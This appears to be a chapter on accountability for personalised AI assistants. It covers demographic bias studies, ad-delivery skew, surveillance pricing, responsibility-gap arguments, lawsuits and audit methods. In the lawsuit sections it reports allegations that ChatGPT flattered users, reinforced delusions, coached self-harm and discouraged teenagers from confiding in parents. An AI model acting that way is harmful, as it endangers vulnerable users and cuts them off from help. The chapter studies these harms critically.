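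*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* tested dialect alongside names, past conversations and explicit labels as cues to a user's race. The researchers sent 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. Dialect and explicit labels often produced an average difference between Black and white users, while names and past conversations produced little or none. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue clearly favoured Black users and another clearly favoured white users. In about a third of cases, a company that tested only one cue would have reached a different conclusion about the direction of the racial gap from the one most cues supported.

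One reason is that models often do not recognise the group a cue is meant to signal. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time from an explicit label, but only about 10% from dialect and less than 2% from past conversations. Another reason is that a cue carries other information. Dialect changes the grammar and reading level of the request, and reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations. OLMo 2 apparently did not infer race from African American English, since it never guessed that a user writing in it was Black, yet it had the largest gaps between answers to that dialect and answers to standard English.

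Names can signal class and ethnicity together. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) found systematic differences in answers to users with different Chilean names, most consistently on questions about employment. OpenAI drew its names largely from American sources, so its results may not carry over to countries where names signal social class more strongly.

Most of the Black participants in the conversations that Kearney and colleagues used also came from Africa, while the study with GPT-5.2 included only people in the United States. This difference may partly explain why past conversations affected salaries in one study and hardly at all in the other.

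Together, the studies make it unlikely that chatbots give people much worse answers because of a first name alone. They also give reason to doubt that a chatbot treats people equally once it has a detailed memory of them or sees how they write. Cases like Ruth's have been studied less, since few of these experiments varied income and none counted how many options a user received.

### Advertisements that choose their own audience

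An employer can ask a platform to show a job advertisement to all adults in a city and still reach mostly men. The employer chooses who may see the advertisement, but the platform decides who among them does. It runs an auction for each space on a user's screen, in which the value of an advertisement depends roughly on

bid × predicted chance of a click.

Suppose an employer bids $5 for a click and the platform predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. Showing the advertisement is then worth 10 cents for a man and 5 cents for a woman. If a rival advertisement is worth 7 cents for everyone, the job advertisement wins every auction for men and loses every auction for women, so a one-percentage-point difference in predicted click rates prevents any women from seeing it.

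Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) tested Facebook's ad delivery in *Discrimination through Optimization* by buying advertisements for different jobs and giving each the same target audience. In the most extreme cases, advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, while those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. To find out whether users' reactions caused the skew, the researchers made some images almost transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the picture. The skew persisted, which suggests that Facebook's automated analysis of the images caused it.

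Facebook could reply that men are more interested in lumber jobs or more likely to qualify for them. To address this, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) compared advertisements for jobs with similar requirements in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*. Domino's delivery drivers are mostly men, while Instacart's delivery workers are more often women. On Facebook, men made up a larger share of the audience for the Domino's advertisement than for the Instacart one. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn. Qualifications do not explain the skew on Facebook, but outsiders could not see which part of Facebook's system produced it.

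Skew can also arise without any stereotype. In *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Lambrecht and Tucker studied an advertisement for careers in science and technology that ran in 191 countries. Over 20% more men than women saw it, although women who saw it were at least as likely as men to click. They attribute the gap to competition from other advertisers, who pay more to reach young women and so outbid a campaign that bids the same amount for everyone.

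In a 2019 settlement with American civil rights groups, Facebook agreed to stop letting advertisers target housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender or postcode. This did not fix disparities in whom Facebook showed the advertisements to. The US Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over housing advertisements in June 2022, and the company settled the same day. It agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which compares the sex and estimated race of the people who have seen an advertisement with those of the eligible audience, and adjusts later delivery to narrow the gap. By the end of 2023, the gap had to be at most 10% for 91.7% of the covered advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race.

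Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that the system reduced the differences but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The settlement allowed this because it measured only the balance of the audience, and counted how often advertisements appeared rather than how many people saw them. A platform can therefore meet such a target partly by showing fewer housing advertisements to the group that used to see more of them.

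The settlement bound only one company and provided for court oversight only until 27 June 2026. In Europe, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in February 2025 that Meta's delivery of job advertisements discriminated by gender, and France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion that October. Neither body can force Meta to change its system. The experiments predate advertising in ChatGPT. The same mechanism could operate there if the system favours advertisements that a user is predicted to click, but a test on Facebook cannot show whether it does.

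### Individual prices

So far Ruth and Colin have seen different flights at the same prices. An agency could also show them the same flight at different prices. *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing* (Schwartz, 2026), written for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, defines surveillance pricing as offering two people the same product at different prices because of their personal data. With dynamic pricing, by contrast, the price changes with the time or the number of seats left but is the same for everyone who looks at the same moment.

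Evidence that companies can set individual prices is stronger than evidence of how often they do. The US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from companies that supply pricing tools and published initial findings in January 2025. These suppliers had at least 250 clients, and their tools could draw on data such as a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements. The documents did not show how much any particular shopper had paid because of the tools.

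In December 2025, the Groundwork Collaborative, an economic policy group, and its partners published a test of real prices on Instacart. *Same Cart, Different Price* reports that 437 volunteers in four cities looked up the same groceries from the same shops at the same time. About three quarters of the products had more than one price, and the highest was up to 23% above the lowest. Instacart replied that it had varied prices at random and had not used personal data. The test could not confirm or refute this, because it did not establish which facts about the shoppers, if any, had affected the prices. Instacart ended the price tests later that month.

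Delta Air Lines caused a similar dispute when it announced in July 2025 that it wanted AI to help set 20% of its domestic fares by the end of the year. Three senators asked whether passengers would pay individual prices. Delta answered that it did not use personal data to set individual fares and had no plans to. An airline can use AI to predict demand for a flight without knowing anything about the person booking it, so the use of AI alone is not evidence of individual pricing.

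#### Disclosure and bans

New York was the first US state to require companies to disclose personalised pricing. Its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025, after a federal judge dismissed a free-speech challenge from a retail trade group. A company that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price must display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" near the price. The law exempts some businesses and uses, including insurers and ride-hailing fares based only on route and time.

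The notice could prompt Ruth to look elsewhere, which a sentence deep in a privacy policy would not. But she can't tell from it which data the company used or whether her price went up or down. If nearly every shop displayed the notice, it would not help her choose between them. She would learn more from seeing the price a customer without a profile would pay.

Lawmakers have since moved to ban surveillance pricing. New Jersey's governor signed a ban in July 2026, together with a one-year moratorium on new electronic shelf labels, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026). New York's legislature passed a ban for certain products and services that could become the third such state law, according to Law360's *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk*. New York City's council approved a ban, the second by a city, as Law360's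 *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* reports.

In August 2026, the FTC proposed that, in certain situations, companies tell consumers when they use personal data to set prices, according to MediaPost's *FTC Proposes 'Personalized Pricing' Disclosures* (2026). TechSpot's *The FTC is cracking down on companies* (2026) reports that the agency said it had no authority to ban the practice but would act against companies that failed to meet its disclosure requirements. The Center for American Progress's *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* (2026) argues that the agency should also limit harmful uses of personal data and give consumers control over how companies use their information to set prices.

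Laws about prices may not help Ruth with her original problem. If each flight costs her the same as it costs Colin, the agency has not charged her an individual price, even if the short list leads her to buy a worse ticket.

#### Who gains and who loses

The main argument for individual prices is that they can let poorer people buy things they could not otherwise afford, as student discounts do. Suppose a seat costs an airline €50 to provide, and Ruth would pay up to €90 for it and Colin up to €200. With one price for both, the airline makes a profit of €150 by charging €200 and selling only to Colin, or €80 by charging €90 and selling to both. It charges €200, and Ruth does not fly. With individual prices she can fly for €90, while Colin pays the same as before.

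The result changes if there are three customers like Ruth. A single price of €90 now earns the airline a profit of €160 from four passengers, more than the €150 it would earn from Colin alone, so everyone can fly for €90. Individual prices would then raise Colin's fare by €110 without lowering anyone else's. Whether individual prices help customers therefore depends on the price the company would otherwise charge everyone.

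Dubé and Misra estimated the effects of personalised pricing in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), using price experiments at the recruitment website ZipRecruiter. They estimated that personalised prices would raise profits by 19% compared with the best single price. More than 60% of customers would pay less, but customers as a whole would be worse off because the others would pay so much more. The customers were businesses buying a subscription, so the figures do not show what would happen to people buying food or flights.

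The argument for individual prices also assumes that poorer customers get the lower prices. An algorithm that maximises profit sets prices according to willingness to pay, which can be high because someone is rich or because she has no alternative. If Ruth had to reach Lisbon for a funeral, she might pay €250 despite having little money, and an assistant that had read her messages could infer this. Individual prices also make overcharging harder to notice, since Ruth can no longer compare her fare with Colin's and assume that any difference comes from the flight.

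A total ban would prevent some of these harms but could end discounts that help poorer customers. A narrower rule could allow discounts from a public price for groups whose membership anyone can check, such as students or pensioners. It would forbid companies from using inferences about a customer's urgency or lack of alternatives. Companies would have less room to tailor prices, and they could still raise the public price to pay for the discounts. But Ruth would know the most she could be charged and would not have to wonder what the assistant had inferred from her messages.

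## What accountability requires and who must answer

Suppose Ruth finds out about the nine missing flights and complains. A week later the agency replies that it uses personalisation to help customers find suitable flights and is always working to improve the service. Nobody has explained why the flights were missing or taken responsibility for it.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had European Union institutions in mind, but the definition fits companies equally well. The agency's letter doesn't meet this definition because the agency was free not to write, and Ruth could do nothing if she found the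 reply evasive. A consumer authority that could demand records, question staff and fine the agency would be a forum in the full sense.

The consequences need only be possible. Bovens avoids the word "sanctions" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get redress for people. The consequences can also come from someone other than the forum, as when a parliament acts on an auditor's report. Researchers who test chatbots can therefore help hold a company to account if a regulator is likely to act on what they publish.

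*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws four questions from this definition: who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. It is easy to answer "to whom" too narrowly, by counting only customers. Ruth's brother is not a customer, but he has good reason to ask why the assistant keeps a note of his debts, and he has nowhere to send the question.

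### Blame, compensation and records

Accountability is different from responsibility in the sense of blame. An engineer who knew that the inference about money was unreliable and kept quiet would be to blame for Ruth's list even if nobody asked about it. A managing director who joined the agency last week would not be to blame, but would still have to explain the list.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate. The agency's insurer could pay Ruth the difference between her ticket and a better one while the agency explained nothing and kept shortening lists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and that focusing only on who must pay leaves out answerability.

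Traceability means that someone can reconstruct from records how a system produced an output. An agency that keeps perfect logs but has no duty to discuss them is traceable but not accountable. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) insist on such distinctions in *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies, yet they define accountability as a "structured capacity of a sociotechnical system" to identify responsible actors, make them justify their choices and enable redress. Cooper and colleagues give a good reason to avoid such wording when they object that the phrase "accountable algorithms" moves the duty from people to technology. Chaturvedi and colleagues count people and organisations as part of the system, so the disagreement is partly about wording, but Bovens's definition makes it clearer that a particular party must explain.

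### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four ways computers let people avoid answering for harm. Cooper and colleagues revisit them for machine learning, and all four apply to a personalised assistant.

**Many hands.** When many people contribute to a system, it may be unclear whose decision caused a harm. Suppose the travel agency rents its language model from one company and its memory service from another. Each party then made different choices and can explain different things:

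| Party | What it chose | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How to train and test the model | Why the model associates coaches and debts with poverty |
| Memory provider | What to store and for how long | Why it filed the brother's debts under Ruth's name |
| Travel agency | The instructions, and how far to rely on inferences | Why a low budget removes flights instead of reordering them |

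Each company might reasonably say its part worked as intended. The memory was a fair record of the conversation, the model made a plausible guess, and the agency only asked for suitable flights. Yet a change by any one of the three companies could have given Ruth the full list. A sensible arrangement would make the agency answer to her first, since she dealt with the agency and it chose the other two. The agency could then demand explanations and money from its suppliers under their contracts.

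Companies often present bugs as natural hazards that nobody could have prevented. This excuse is more plausible for machine learning, because even good models make statistical errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tool that recognises skin cancer with 94% accuracy, whose developers can dismiss any single mistake as expected. If the travel agency estimates the budgets of 100,000 customers with the same accuracy, 6,000 get a wrong estimate. No engineer can prevent every error, but somebody at the agency decided that 94% was good enough and that a customer should lose nine flights when the estimate is wrong.

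**The computer as scapegoat.** The agency might tell Ruth that "the AI selected these flights". Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet contributes to the harm but has no intentions. Companies can also blame mathematics. When journalists reported racial bias in a tool that predicts reoffending, its maker, Northpointe, replied that different measures of fairness are incompatible. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a result of this kind, but a company still has to defend its choice of measure.

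Software companies claim strong rights over their products but use their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for what the products do. The agency owns the assistant, profits from what it learns about Ruth and may refuse to let outsiders examine it by claiming trade secrecy. But in its terms, the agency warns her that the assistant's suggestions may be inaccurate.

### The responsibility gap, premise by premise

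These barriers hide people who are responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias makes the stronger claim that for some harms there is no such person. One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer replies that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody could have predicted the delay. The argument runs as follows:

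1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose otherwise.
2. The maker of a learning machine lacks this control, because the machine goes on changing through experience after its release.
3. The operator lacks it too, because nobody can supervise a machine that is faster or better informed than its supervisor.
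4. The machine cannot bear responsibility itself. Matthias largely takes this for granted.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

Some harms will therefore occur for which nobody can justly be blamed. The travel assistant seems to be such a case, because its profile of Ruth came from messages she wrote long after the agency launched it.

The first premise is too demanding if it requires control over the particular outcome. A driver who speeds through a village cannot know whom he will hit, but he is responsible because he controlled the risk. People can also accept liability in advance for things they do not fully control, as the keeper of a dangerous animal does. Cooper and colleagues recommend strict liability, which requires compensation without proof of fault, for a range of harms to which many people contribute. Those best placed to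 prevent the harms, rather than the victims, would then bear the cost of bad luck.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, warn that such rules can become "legal solutionism" if lawmakers expect them to solve the whole problem. They distinguish the gap in blame from three others, and compensation alone closes none of the four. Professionals may be unable to explain their own decisions, as when one of the agency's staff cannot tell Ruth why her list is short. Citizens may get no explanation from public bodies that rely on privately built AI. The people who design or use a system may not see preventing harm as part of their job.

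The second premise is true of details but much less true of kinds of harm. A developer chooses what to reward in training, and a deployer chooses what the product should achieve. Both can test for predictable failures before release. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without a proper warning. In another, he accepts that makers can predict errors statistically, but replies that a statistic does not guarantee that a machine won't err. This reply is weak because responsibility for a risk does not require a guarantee. The agency could know that thousands of customers would get a wrong estimate, even though it could not know that Ruth would be among the 6,000 who did.

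Matthias also contrasts neural networks with older programs that store facts as readable symbols, which people can inspect and correct. A chatbot with memory combines the two: its notes are readable text that the agency can check much as it would check a customer file, and only the model's inferences from them are hidden in the network. His argument is therefore weaker for the notes than for the inferences.

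The agency can supervise the assistant without watching every conversation by deciding beforehand what an inference may do. For instance, it could allow an estimated budget to reorder flights but never to remove them. Some lawyers would deny the fourth premise by making AI systems legal persons, but a system with no money of its own could compensate Ruth only if a company funded it. The fifth premise is framed as an all-or-nothing choice, but the agency could keep the assistant and stop it from guessing incomes.

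Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that learning machines did not create the gap in blame, since bureaucracies and corporations have long produced harms that no individual could have predicted or prevented. But they think AI makes the problem worse because it is hard to explain. These objections leave a smaller gap, which is harm of a kind that even a careful company could not have foreseen. Nobody deserves blame for such harm, but the company can still owe an explanation and repair, because accountability does not depend on blame.

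### What personalisation adds

Accountability for personalised AI systems depends unusually heavily on records, because a forum cannot judge an answer that nobody can reproduce. A badly adjusted lift delays everyone in the building, and they can compare their experiences, but Ruth's list of flights appeared only once and only to her. If she rings the agency, the employee who tries the same request from another account may get all fourteen flights and conclude that nothing is wrong.

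The system also changes between an event and the inquiry into it. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that providers update models and instructions after release, so a regulator may inspect a different system from the one that runs the following week. Memory also changes the system, differently for each user and without a new release.

The parties can also disagree about who is owed the account. Cooper and colleagues ask whether the makers of an assistant that errs more often about one group should answer to the whole group, which bore the higher risk, or only to the member who was harmed. In the travel case, both the group and the individual have a claim. Ruth needs to know why she got the list she did, while an authority acting for poorer customers needs to know how often the assistant shortens lists like hers.

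The most distinctive complication is that users help shape what they receive. Matthias observes that as a programmer's influence over a learning machine falls, the influence of its surroundings, including its users, rises. After six months, Ruth's questions, clicks and bookings have shaped her list as much as anything the agency typed, so some of the responsibility may seem to have passed to her.

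But Ruth's influence over the assistant does not amount to control. By Matthias's first premise, she would need to know what her messages were doing, and she did not know that asking about coaches could take flights off her lists. Her bookings are also imperfect evidence of what she wants. Suppose four out of five flights on her lists are cheap and she picks among them at random. About 80% of her bookings will be cheap, and an assistant that treats those bookings as her taste will take them as confirmation that she prefers cheap flights, when it is learning partly from its own earlier choices.

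Chaturvedi and colleagues treat the end user as part of the forum rather than as a party that must answer to it. But they hold a professional, such as a doctor who relies on a chatbot, answerable for interpreting its output. This distinction seems right, because the doctor has a duty to a patient and the training to question the output, while Ruth, as an end user, has neither.

### "The user asked for it"

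A company might reply that it only gave users what they requested. Cooper and colleagues describe a related defence as using "the human user as scapegoat". They give the example of Tesla's Autopilot, where blaming drivers for misuse can obscure misleading claims about what the system does.

The defence is sound if the user asked for the result, knew roughly what it would leave out and could easily reverse it. An instruction to "keep it cheap" meets these conditions, but turning memory on does not.

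Responsibility is harder to assign when a user knowingly asks for something harmful. Suppose a man tells his assistant never to criticise his business plan, and he loses his savings. He chose the flattery and bears much of the responsibility. But a climbing guide must still turn back in a storm even if the client asked for a difficult route, and a company that sells an assistant as an adviser takes on some of the same responsibility. It should at least warn the man that the assistant's praise no longer means anything. The company's duty is greater if the user is a child or in a crisis, and a user's request cannot excuse harm to anyone else.

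OpenAI has used a form of this defence in court. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that OpenAI had fostered dependence through features including memory and excessive agreement. OpenAI answered that he had misused the product. The company's terms required parental consent for minors and prohibited users from bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

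The warnings are relevant to whether the chatbot caused the death. The terms of service are a weaker argument, since a company can forbid a use and still expect it to happen. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This does not establish what the company knew in April, but after August it could hardly call such failures unforeseeable.

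### How the law assigns answers

Blaming an AI system has not worked well as a legal defence. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal heard the case of Jake Moffatt, who had relied on Air Canada's chatbot when it wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline denied liability for the chatbot's advice. The tribunal took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, rejected that argument and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

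Some American states have written the same principle into law. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A 2024 Utah law similarly rules out blaming generative AI for breaches of consumer protection law. The California law leaves other defences open, including evidence about foreseeability and the fault of other people, so a company can still try to blame the user.

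#### Private suits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component, which is one way for a court to extend liability beyond the company that offers the product.

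Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, but did not publish the terms. Settlements can compensate families sooner than a trial would, but they usually produce neither a judgement nor a public explanation. The companies may therefore have faced consequences without being fully accountable in Bovens's sense. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI alone now faces dozens of private suits.

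#### The states against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The complaint also describes ChatGPT's memory and its default setting for learning from conversations, PPC Land reports. According to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026), the state also wants to hold Altman, the chief executive, personally liable, which would keep responsibility from being spread among so many people that no one answers for it. In September, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and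 place restrictions on OpenAI*).

Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. As Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. They want penalties, damages, deletion of data and changes to how ChatGPT works.

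Arizona's allegations bear most directly on personalisation. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports the state's claim that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, authorities or friends. If this is true, ChatGPT gathers more information about teenagers while making them less likely to confide in people who might notice a problem.

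The states rely mainly on consumer protection law, though they also allege that OpenAI created a public nuisance. Relying on consumer protection law avoids much of the argument about responsibility gaps, because a court may be able to decide whether OpenAI told the truth about its product without deciding who wrote a particular reply. New Mexico used the same approach against Meta over children's safety and won $942 million in penalties and other relief.

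OpenAI replies that it has built protections for young people that many other AI products lack, and that "no system can be perfect". It points to parental controls and break reminders, and says it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. By its figures, nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. That average reveals little about the minority who talk to a chatbot for hours, and the suits are about that kind of user. No system is perfect, but this defence resembles the excuse about bugs, because the dispute is over which failures OpenAI knew about and what it told the public. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* expects the company also to invoke the First Amendment and to argue that the people harmed were already in crisis.

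#### Product liability in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly includes software. Several of its rules meet the barriers described above:

- If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them.
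- A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses.
- When judging whether a product is defective, a court considers its ability to go on learning after release.
- A company cannot exclude its liability through its terms of service.

A victim's own fault can reduce or remove the compensation, so companies can still argue, to a limited extent, that the user asked for it. Unless national law provides otherwise, companies can also escape liability by proving that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This exception is close to the small gap that remains of Matthias's argument, but the company has to prove that it applies.

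The directive would not help Ruth, because it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not a purely financial loss such as a worse or more expensive ticket. Consumer law against misleading omissions offers her a better chance, since five flights that look like a complete answer might well mislead an ordinary customer.

She is unlikely to sue over one ticket, but a consumer organisation might sue for everyone affected. If half of the agency's 6,000 wrong estimates shortened somebody's list, and each of those cost €40 on average, the total would be €120,000. The organisation would first have to find out whose lists the assistant had shortened.

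## Records and audits of systems that answer each person differently

The consumer organisation might begin its search for customers whose lists the assistant shortened by asking for flights to Lisbon itself. But the assistant would make that list for the organisation's own account, and it could easily contain all fourteen flights. An audit is a structured examination of a system against stated criteria, by its maker or by outsiders. Auditors usually examine something many people share, such as a price list or a standard contract, but the travel assistant has no standard answer. Repeating Ruth's own search may not help either, since the assistant's memories of her or the model may have changed since then.

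### Invented accounts and paired profiles

An outside auditor can test a travel agency's chat assistant by opening accounts for invented customers. One account spends a few weeks asking about overnight coaches and debts, another asks about hotel upgrades, and then both ask for the same flights. This tests the product that customers use, including its memory and hidden instructions, and doesn't require the agency's cooperation. But the auditor decides what a poor customer would ask, and a few weeks of scripted chat may produce a much less detailed user model than years of real use. The test also can't show how many real customers get short lists of flights.

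A paired-profile test is a counterfactual test in which two invented users differ in one fact. Researchers often put the profiles straight into the model's instructions, which is easy and isolates the effect of that fact. But this bypasses the product's memory, so it can miss faults in what the system stores or retrieves. The studies of demographic cues also found that the way a tester conveys the fact can reverse the result.

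Both methods need many repetitions because chatbots vary their answers at random. If the assistant shortens the list in 30% of searches with the poorer profile and 10% with the richer one, ten searches with each profile would produce about three short lists against one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 200 searches each, the counts would be about 60 and 20, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

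Auditors can count flights more easily than they can measure prose, so they often have another language model compare the answers. Lucas and colleagues cite research in which an answer's position biased these comparisons by 5 to 15 percentage points. An auditor can detect this bias by running each comparison in both orders.

### Data that users donate

Real customers can request their own data and pass it to researchers, as the participants did in both studies of ChatGPT's saved memories. These donations show what the system stored about them, including mistakes that an auditor would not think to invent. However, volunteers may differ from other users, and the company decides what the export contains. A list of memories also does not show which of them affected a particular answer.

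The consumer organisation would need many donors. If the agency has wrong estimates for 6% of its customers and half of those estimates shorten a list, 500 donors would include about 15 people with wrongly shortened lists. The organisation could not identify these people from the lists alone, because it would not know which flights the assistant had left out.

### Estimating a hidden user model from its effects

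A user model's effects are visible in a system's answers even if the company discloses nothing about the model. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents UMPeek, a method that infers the user model from these effects. It needs only ordinary requests and never asks the system what it remembers.

Applied to Ruth's account, with her permission, the method would run as follows:

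1. Ask for flights without mentioning price. If the assistant picks cheap ones, record a hypothesis: the user model says she is short of money.
2. Repeat the request to see whether the choice recurs.
3. Switch to another task that leaves price open, such as finding a hotel. A cheap hostel supports the hypothesis. An expensive hotel contradicts it and fits a rival explanation, that she saves on transport to spend more elsewhere.
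4. Choose each further task to separate the explanations that remain, and accept a claim only if the choices support it and none contradicts it.

Li and colleagues scored the accepted claims by precision P, the share that matched what the system held, and recall R, the share of what it held that the claims recovered. They combined the two as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

In nearly 49,000 tests with three memory systems, UMPeek scored 0.619, while the best of seven earlier methods scored 0.100. The choice of questions mattered more than their number. On a smaller balanced set, UMPeek scored 0.651 with about 15 follow-up requests, while a fixed sequence of about the same length scored 0.281. The first answer alone scored 0.003.

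The researchers also fed invented histories to commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0. In one case, a request for lesser-known places in Iceland returned photogenic locations, and UMPeek inferred that the user liked travel photography. With at most three requests per test, UMPeek's average precision and recall were both 0.50. The precision may be an underestimate, because each test had only one reference fact and a true claim about anything else counted as an error. Each service had only 20 tests, all on facts the researchers had confirmed it had kept, so the scores do not measure how much of the information stored about an ordinary user the method would recover.

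The consumer organisation can use a method with this error rate to decide where to look, but the method is not accurate enough to prove a complaint. It also misses anything in the user model that does not affect the tasks tested, and it cannot show whether the agency was right to use the information it held.

Li and colleagues present UMPeek as a privacy attack, because a business that deals with someone's AI agent could use it to learn about that person. They tested a defence that compares each choice with the one the agent would have made without personalisation, and withholds choices that reveal too much. The defence cut the average score to 0.187 but made the agent worse at its tasks. Adopting it would also make a company's product harder for outsiders to audit.

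### Tests inside the company

The same comparison, with and without personalisation, makes a good internal audit, and no outside method can match it for realism or scale. The agency could take 10,000 past requests at random, run each one again without the inferred income and count the flights. OpenAI's study of user names used a similar method on real ChatGPT messages.

However, the company chooses what to test and what to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies often give too little detail about their evaluations for outsiders to repeat them and check the results. The agency's test would show that an inference shortened a list, but someone would have to ask the customers to find out whether the inference was false.

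### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act could give outsiders some of the advantages that companies have. *Regulating pressing systemic risks* explains that it lets "vetted researchers" request unpublished data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. The researcher applies to a national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, which checks the request and passes it to the company.

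The EU added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT counts as a search engine partly because the Act has no category for AI platforms. This may lead to disputes over whether researchers can ask about memory in conversations that involve no search. Booking.com is also on the list, but Ruth's agency would be covered only if it were about as large.

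The procedure has started slowly. One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. In February 2026 it learned that it had failed on five of seven counts (DSA Observatory, 2026, *If at first you don’t succeed*). The regulator found, among other things, that the team had not shown enough independence from commercial interests. By May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests, but no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*).

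There is also dispute over what data researchers will get. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that the law never defines "data", which lets companies reduce it to aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. Average list lengths by postcode might show that poorer areas see fewer flights, but they could not show how the assistant produced any one list. The European Commission's detailed rules partly address this problem. Under them, the catalogues in which companies describe their data need not be complete and should not limit what researchers request.

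### What a record of one answer must contain

None of these methods can recover a past answer unless somebody kept a record of it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes keeping technical events and human decisions in a single chronological log. In the paper's example, a customer follows a bank chatbot's advice on mortgages and later learns that the recommended product was unsuitable. The bank has to establish which model version was running, with which prompts and settings, and who approved it. In many companies, these facts are scattered across configuration files and email threads. The proposed log would record each approval, and each decision to waive a normal check, with a name, a reason and a scope.

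The log also makes tampering detectable. Each entry eᵢ carries a hash, a short code computed from the entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

If someone alters an old entry in a hash-chained log, its hash no longer matches and the chain breaks. A company that controls the whole log could still recompute every hash, so Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding digital signatures or registering the log with an outside timestamping service. Neither measure can prove that an entry was true when it was written.

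Their software protects privacy by storing hashes of requests and answers, with at most a short preview of the text. A hash can confirm that Ruth's copy of her list is genuine, but nobody can recover the list from it. To reconstruct an answer, the agency must keep the full text somewhere, which weakens privacy.

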